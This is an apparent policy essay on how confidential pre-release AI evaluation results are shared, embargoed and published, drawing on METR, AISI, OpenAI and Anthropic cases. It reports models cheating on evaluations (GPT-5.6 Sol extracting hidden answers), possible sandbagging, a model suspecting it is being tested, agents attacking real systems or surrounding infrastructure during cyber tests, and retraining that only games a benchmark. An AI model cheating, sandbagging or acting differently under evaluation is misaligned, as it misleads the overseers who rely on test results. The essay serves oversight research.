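An American official who leaks classified test results can face up to ten years in prison. Under a separate federal law, an official who leaks a company's trade secrets can face up to one year in prison and must be fired. The executive order itself gives developers no right to sue the government if their information gets out. Most fines in the EU and the two states are for developers that fail to report, whereas election laws punish those who publish too soon.

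None of these rules specifies a public event that ends confidentiality, as the closing of the polls does for exit polls. If a developer abandoned a model after alarming tests, a regulator could withhold the results indefinitely. The public might never learn that the model existed, even if another company was about to build a similar one.

The rules also leave developers largely free to disclose what they choose. A company could announce a good early score while the regulator kept quiet about a bad one, much as Orexigen publicised its early heart results after they had begun to weaken. Article 78 allows authorities to issue warnings, so the AI Office might be able to correct a misleading announcement. Outsiders can't check whether the American framework contains a similar provision.

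## What happened when outsiders tested models before release

Before developers release some frontier models, outside evaluators test them and occasionally report early results. Few rules require this, so the evaluator and the developer usually settle the terms in a private agreement.

### METR's preliminary results on GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the model's release on 7 August, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. These dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model researched and miclchen spot-checked. The list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the GPT-5 evaluation to 7 August, so the public got the findings less than a week after METR shared its preliminary results.

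The timeline doesn't show who received the preliminary results. OpenAI was METR's partner in the test and presumably got them, but there is no public sign that a regulator did.

A score alone would have left out much of what METR learned when it tested GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system's review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also relied partly on OpenAI to judge how far it could trust its own results, since OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

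The publication terms favoured OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that evaluators worked under nondisclosure agreements before the release and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR published its full report, but OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its own system card. The outside tests finished after OpenAI had deployed GPT-5 widely within the company, so delaying the release would not have kept its staff from using the model before those tests were done.

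### From three working days to several weeks

The EU's Code of Practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks without holidays. METR's access to GPT-5 began exactly 20 business days before the release, but the testing itself took three weeks. Most of the other periods that miclchen collected are shorter:

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
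|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
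| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints |

Some of these figures measure access to the model and others measure active testing. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. Many developers have disclosed no duration, so the table may not be typical of the industry.

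Companies have reported longer periods for some other models. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator of Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks. xAI told the institute that its longest was more than five weeks. Neither company named its evaluators, which makes the answers hard to check.

Under AISI's tiered scheme, three working days is barely enough for automated tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also had too little time with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. A regulator that received only completed assessments would not have known that Apollo had looked at the model and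 declined to judge it.

Sometimes the evaluator can't test. During an AISI cyber test, AI agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the pause. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. A minimum testing period would not have helped a regulator that depended on the paused evaluations.

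### Who may publish the findings

The Future of Life Institute compared developers' terms for letting outside evaluators publish findings on 2025 models. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. OpenAI required approval for findings from pre-release tests, but evaluators could freely publish about tests they ran independently on the released model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, also allowed publication without approval after release. Outside evaluators gave Google DeepMind their data and analyses, and the company's own experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.

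The developer can also receive early findings under these arrangements. Outside organisations testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that it could try to reproduce them. This helps to catch errors, but the developer then knows the results while it is still preparing the release. A developer could also learn results less visibly, by examining its own records of the tests, but signatories of the EU Code promise not to store or analyse evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission.

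A developer's right to approve an evaluator's report can matter even when the developer never uses it to change a conclusion. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. Both sides informally understood that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

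Anthropic offered stronger terms in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR gets access similar to an employee's and publishes the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

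Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Although Anthropic had no veto, it could redact any non-public information. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster.

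METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know they are missing much of the argument, but they can't check it. Redactions had mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions.

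In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Embedded assessors can see more than an outside tester who only sends questions to a model. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. Such a delay would work like the proposed embargo only if the assessor could share its findings with a regulator in the meantime. The regulator would also need the unredacted version, since the public one may leave out the evidence a regulator most needs to judge the findings.

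### One model, three time horizons

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a headline figure can depend on a single scoring choice. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

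| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The first figure alone might have reassured a regulator, and the last alone might have led it to try to stop the release, though both come from the same runs. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, and the highest estimate is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

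METR considered none of the three figures robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, so it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. Cheating is also a problem beyond this model. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

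### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

In November 2026 AISI gave three OpenAI models a harder kind of test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no deliberately weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

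The test also closely resembled the arrangement an embargo would create. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, and AISI published its own results on 1 December. A government body therefore had the results more than two weeks before the public did, and the model was already on the market for most of that time.

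GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, that would put its true success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence. But more runs can't correct a problem that affects all of them, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that did:

- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI compared their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.
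- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection.
- AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

The test showed that the model could find its own way through a hardened network from a favourable starting point. A regulator that knew only the score might also have concluded that anyone could use the public model to break into a well-defended company from outside, which the test did not show. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version, with one start outside the network and another from an existing foothold.

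The regulator could also have made the opposite mistake and dismissed the result after hearing about the setup error. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and still failed every time, so the error had not made the network easy. According to Thesis9, both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI also expects the models to be capable of more than the test showed.

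The widely reported time of 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, came from the fastest of the 12 runs. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168.

### A model that suspects it is being tested

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a different problem, which arises in tests of what a model tends to do. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Such a model may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. A regulator that saw only a low rate of bad behaviour could expect the same rate after release.

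The 96% figure doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour for the testers, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and can conclude that it is without behaving differently. The figure also depends on how realistic the test is, because a model can recognise an unrealistic scenario more easily.

Looking only at the remaining 4% of cases would not solve the problem. In a hypothetical suite of 500 cases, that would leave 20. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Those cases might also be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or offering less temptation. A better check would be to run the model on more and less realistic versions of the same tasks and see whether its behaviour changes.

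### No public case of a leaked or revised confidential result

There appears to be no public case in which a government received an early evaluation result in confidence and the result then leaked or needed revision. In the nearest examples, the evaluators published the findings themselves.

AISI's results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed with a newer checkpoint. The first checkpoint completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This is weak evidence of progress, because if the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 attempts on an industrial control network are clearer evidence, since no earlier model had succeeded there. The first result on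 the 32-step attack may still have been accurate for the earlier checkpoint.

AISI also estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The first estimate implies that task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and the second about 5.9-fold. Later models exceeded even the faster trend, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that this could be a one-time jump. A government that had planned around the November estimate would have greatly underestimated progress.

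The clearest example of governments labelling a result as early is the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026, which the two institutes called a "preliminary assessment". They found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability, according to AISI's summary. Because they published the assessment openly, it offers little evidence of how well a confidential channel works.

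An evaluator can leave a record of its revisions, as METR (2026) did in May when it published both the original and updated versions of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, with an appendix explaining the differences. The updated version found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Confidential channels rarely leave such a record. Only the developer, the evaluator and the government can compare an early figure with the final one, and nondisclosure agreements or secrecy laws may prevent all three from doing so in public. The final report may contain only the last figure. If the model changed between the two, outsiders can't tell whether a different score reflects a correction or a new checkpoint. It can also be hard to explain what is missing. METR found that it could not clearly describe some of Anthropic's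 redactions without revealing the information they protected.

Leaks are just as hard to count. Everyone could see the exit poll figures leaked online in 2004, but a figure passed to a single investor may leave no trace. The public learned how far the early results of the LIGHT drug trial had spread inside Orexigen only because the FDA disclosed the breach and shareholders sued. Without a similar disclosure or lawsuit, a leak of AI evaluation results could remain unknown, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that confidentiality has held.

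## When the developer acts on its own early results

A developer that sees a bad early score can retrain the model, add safeguards, rerun the test, drop the model or move the release date, whereas a pollster who sees a surprising midday figure cannot change the votes or the closing time.

The developer's ability to change the result is partly good, because a safety test is useful only if it can affect what the developer does. But if an embargo ends at release, the developer's control over the release date has no such benefit, because the developer can delay release to keep its own bad results secret for longer.

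### Four weeks with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, posted on 7 August 2026, gives a preliminary result for the model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. The night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

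OpenAI acted immediately, while it was still testing the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. It did not say whether it had already told any government, so the public may have heard as early as the regulators did.

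On 18 August many Astra jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, which it now judged good enough for release. The system card appeared two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

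OpenAI acted on the early result before it had the final one, and the early result held up. But none of the three posts gives an original release date, so outsiders can't tell how far the result moved that date. OpenAI also set the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided they were sufficient.

### Who decides what a result means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" abilities, the level below "Critical". A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. A group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards. OpenAI says the group may recommend approving the deployment, running more evaluations or strengthening the safeguards, and that senior management then decides.

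At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that the company's models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

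Most developers have written down some conditions for stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of 12 companies' policies and for halting development in eight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 such policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A regulator with both the early result and the developer's policy would often still be unable to predict what the developer would do. However, these percentages rate only the written policies, and a company may act more cautiously than its policy requires.

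Developers can also rewrite the policy as results arrive. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

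Both companies may have had good reasons. But Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Anthropic does publish such a record.

Rivals can also affect the decision to release a model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, under an earlier revision of its framework, would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. If an embargo ends when the model is released, its end date could then depend on another company's launch.

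### Good and bad reactions to an early score

A regulator should want a developer to respond to early results by fixing faults and delaying releases. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In the company's tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Retraining does harm when the model learns to pass the test but still has the fault. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 40 harmful requests. The developer trains it on those 40 and runs the same test again, and the model complies with none. On 40 new requests of the same kind, it complies with 16. The compliance rate has fallen only from 50% to 40%, but a regulator that saw only the second run would think the fault had disappeared.

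The remedy is to score the repaired model on tasks that nobody used for the repair. OpenAI did something similar for a different reason. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but the company worried that the model had seen the material before. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently.

OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the systems around them when a task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had trained Astra to respect safety restrictions and also designed the test. An outside evaluator with its own tasks could better judge how well the improvement carries over to other situations.

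A developer can also misuse early results without changing the model. It can rerun a test until the model passes, which is easy when scores vary by chance. It can also release the model before a test that is going badly has finished. Suppose the rules treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least 20 of 100 tasks, and the model has solved 15 of the first 40, which were chosen at random. At that rate it would finish with about 37. If the developer releases it now, it can truthfully report that the model has not reached the limit.

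A regulator that receives only the final score can't tell a real repair from these tactics. If it also has the early score, it can ask what changed and test the explanation. The developer's ability to react is therefore a stronger reason to send results to a regulator early than to withhold them until testing ends.

### Why release is a poor end point

A model's release has clear advantages as a deadline for reports and as the end of an embargo. Everyone can see when it happens, and by then the tested model should be close to the final one. Developers already publish system cards at launch, so a new reporting duty would fit an existing routine. Most importantly, companies want to release their models, so a regulator that could block a launch until it had a full report would rarely have to press for one.

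The same pressure rewards haste, because when the law requires a report before launch, each day spent improving it delays sales. Anthropic's experience suggests that a little extra time can matter a lot. In its published record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in 2024 it completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The delay let its teams improve elicitation, and the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Fixed deadlines like this one can therefore cause haste too. But Anthropic only had to admit that it missed the deadline, whereas a late report would delay the product if release depended on it.

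Serious harm can also occur before release. In the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents compromised an outside party's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. The internal test was therefore more dangerous in this respect than public use would have been, yet a duty tied to release rests on the assumption that risk begins at launch.

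Companies increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or corrupt its successors' training data. Developers must describe internal use in the EU Code's Model Report, but the report is not due until launch. Duties that apply only at release also give a developer a reason to keep its most capable model in-house.

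A release can also happen in stages. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later, while making the rest of the model widely available. An embargo that ended "at release" would have to specify which of these dates counted.

Anthropic no longer ties all of its reporting to launches. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. This promise covers only risks from automated research or from serious misbehaviour by the model, so a new ability to help attackers would not trigger it. Anthropic's own determination starts the 30-day period.

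Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A developer could not avoid that deadline by postponing a launch, but a dangerous finding made the day after a report might go unreported for almost three months. To prevent that delay, a regulator could require immediate notice of certain findings. It could still demand a full report before release to keep its leverage over the launch.

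### Day 10 of a 30-day test

Suppose a developer has 30 days to test a model on 100 tasks before its planned release. The developer's staff already use the model for programming. On day 10, with 40 tasks complete, the record of one run appears to show the model taking over a simulated company network without help. Checking the record for a scoring error will take three days.

If the rules require silence until testing is complete, only the developer can act for the next 20 days. It can restrict staff access, repair the model or carry on as before. The regulator can't send its own testers, and the agencies that protect computer networks can't prepare. If the developer abandons the test on day 11, testing is never completed, so the duty to report doesn't arise. Under this rule, false alarms don't affect outsiders because they never hear of them, but outsiders could be seriously harmed if the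 danger is real.

If the developer gives immediate confidential notice, the regulator knows about the early result by day 11. It can then read the run record, arrange an independent test, warn the agencies that protect networks and press the developer to limit internal use. The law determines what it can order before the model reaches the market. If the alarm proves false on day 13, officials have lost some working time and the developer has lost up to three days of internal use. The developer would lose more if officials had already persuaded it to postpone the launch.

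If the alarm is genuine, the developer may delay the release to day 60 while it repairs the model. An embargo that ends at release would then last until day 60, and it would never end if the developer dropped the model.

A fixed publication date removes that control. The developer would still notify the regulator on day 10, but it would also publish a statement on day 30, or at release if that came first. The statement would say what the finding was, whether anyone had confirmed it, what the developer had done about it and which tests were unfinished. It would leave out details that could help an attacker. If the finding proved to be a false alarm on day 13, the statement would include both the finding and the correction. The developer would still face some embarrassment, and rivals would learn that it had a model in testing.

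| Rule | Who can act from day 11 | If release moves to day 60 | Who pays for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence until completion | The developer | The regulator learns when testing ends, if it ends | The developer, if it chooses to pause |
| Immediate confidential notice, secret until release | The developer, the regulator and anyone the regulator may warn | The public waits until day 60 | The developer through delay, the regulator through staff time |
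| Immediate confidential notice, public on day 30 at the latest | The same, and the public from day 30 | The public still learns on day 30 | The same, with some damage to the developer's reputation |

The fixed date is riskiest if the fault is real and still present on day 30, particularly if outsiders already have access to the model. The regulator could be allowed to grant one short extension, but it should announce the extension publicly. The developer should not be able to extend the date itself.

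The example also shows why the developer should not be alone in deciding whether to pause. Let C be the cost of pausing internal use for the three-day check, H the harm from not pausing if the alarm is genuine, and p the probability that it is genuine. For society as a whole, a pause is worthwhile if

p × H > C

If the harm H is 50 times the cost C of a pause, pausing is worthwhile for society whenever the probability of harm p is above 2%. But if the developer would bear the whole cost of the pause and only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would serve its own interest by pausing only when p was above 20%. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds differ whenever other people would suffer most of the harm.

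A regulator has the opposite bias. It loses little from a pause but would face blame for a disaster, so it may demand a pause even when a disaster is very unlikely. Limiting the first pause to the three days needed for the check would reduce the damage from both biases.

### Candour and misleading figures

Defenders of confidentiality argue that developers will report bad results sooner if the results do not immediately become public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes giving summaries to the public and sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Some information would become public after a short delay. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* adds that early warning could make governments less likely to overreact. It also argues that sharing commercial secrets with a government should not raise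 the competition-law concerns raised when rivals share them privately with each other.

This is a good argument for keeping the first days confidential, but confidentiality protects a developer from the press and its rivals, not from the regulator. A developer that expected every early alarm to bring an order like the 90-minute directive to Anthropic would have a reason to test late, or not very thoroughly. A reporting rule could reduce that incentive by penalising late notice but never a prompt report that turned out to be wrong.

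The Astra case suggests that a company may be candid without any embargo, since OpenAI announced its finding within a day. But OpenAI was then dealing with the Hugging Face incident, which gave it a strong reason to look careful. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable is also partly an advertisement. A company with a less flattering result, such as a model that deceives its users, might be less forthcoming.

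The argument that unfinished results can mislead people is stronger. On 27 March 2026, news spread of an unreleased Anthropic model called Capybara that was expected to improve on earlier ones in areas including cybersecurity. ShareCompare (2026) reported that by mid-afternoon in London, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Tenable were down 5.4% and 8.3% respectively. The bank Berenberg commented that Anthropic had not confirmed the news and that the abilities under discussion were not new in principle. The fall shows how strongly investors can react before anyone has published a test result, though it doesn't prove that they were wrong.

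A raw score from 40% of a test suite could cause a similar reaction and then prove wrong. This is a good reason not to publish on day 10, but a much weaker one on day 30, when the developer and the regulator have had 20 days to check the finding and can state what remains uncertain.

A fixed date has a commercial drawback. Companies may regard release dates as sensitive, because rivals could change their own plans to get ahead. Publishing a finding about an unreleased model would give rivals a clue to its timing and might lead them to rush their own tests. The regulator would have to weigh that risk against the danger of letting the developer keep the public uninformed for as long as it likes.

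### Trading on early information

There appears to be no documented case of anyone trading on unpublished AI evaluation results. The known cases involve trading on other company secrets, mostly in prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, including Polymarket, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing raised suspicion but does not prove that the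 bettors had inside knowledge.

In the largest of these cases, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with using unpublished data on the year's most popular searches to win more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Fortune (2026). The allegations remain unproven, and his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

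Outside evaluators could face the same temptation as a developer's staff. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a case involving an accounting firm, whose employees, like outside evaluators, see clients' confidential information before the public does.

Someone who learned of the dangerous result on day 10 could bet that the model would miss its planned release date, without knowing anything else about the company's plans. They could also sell shares in companies that the model might harm. An embargo that barred recipients only from trading the developer's shares would allow both. In the Capybara case, it would not have covered shares in CrowdStrike or Tenable.

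A trading ban would need to cover prediction markets and the shares of competitors and other affected companies, and to bind officials and evaluators as well as the developer's staff. With a fixed publication date, the recipients in the example would hold valuable information for up to 20 days. If the embargo ended only at release, they could hold it for as long as the developer kept postponing the release.
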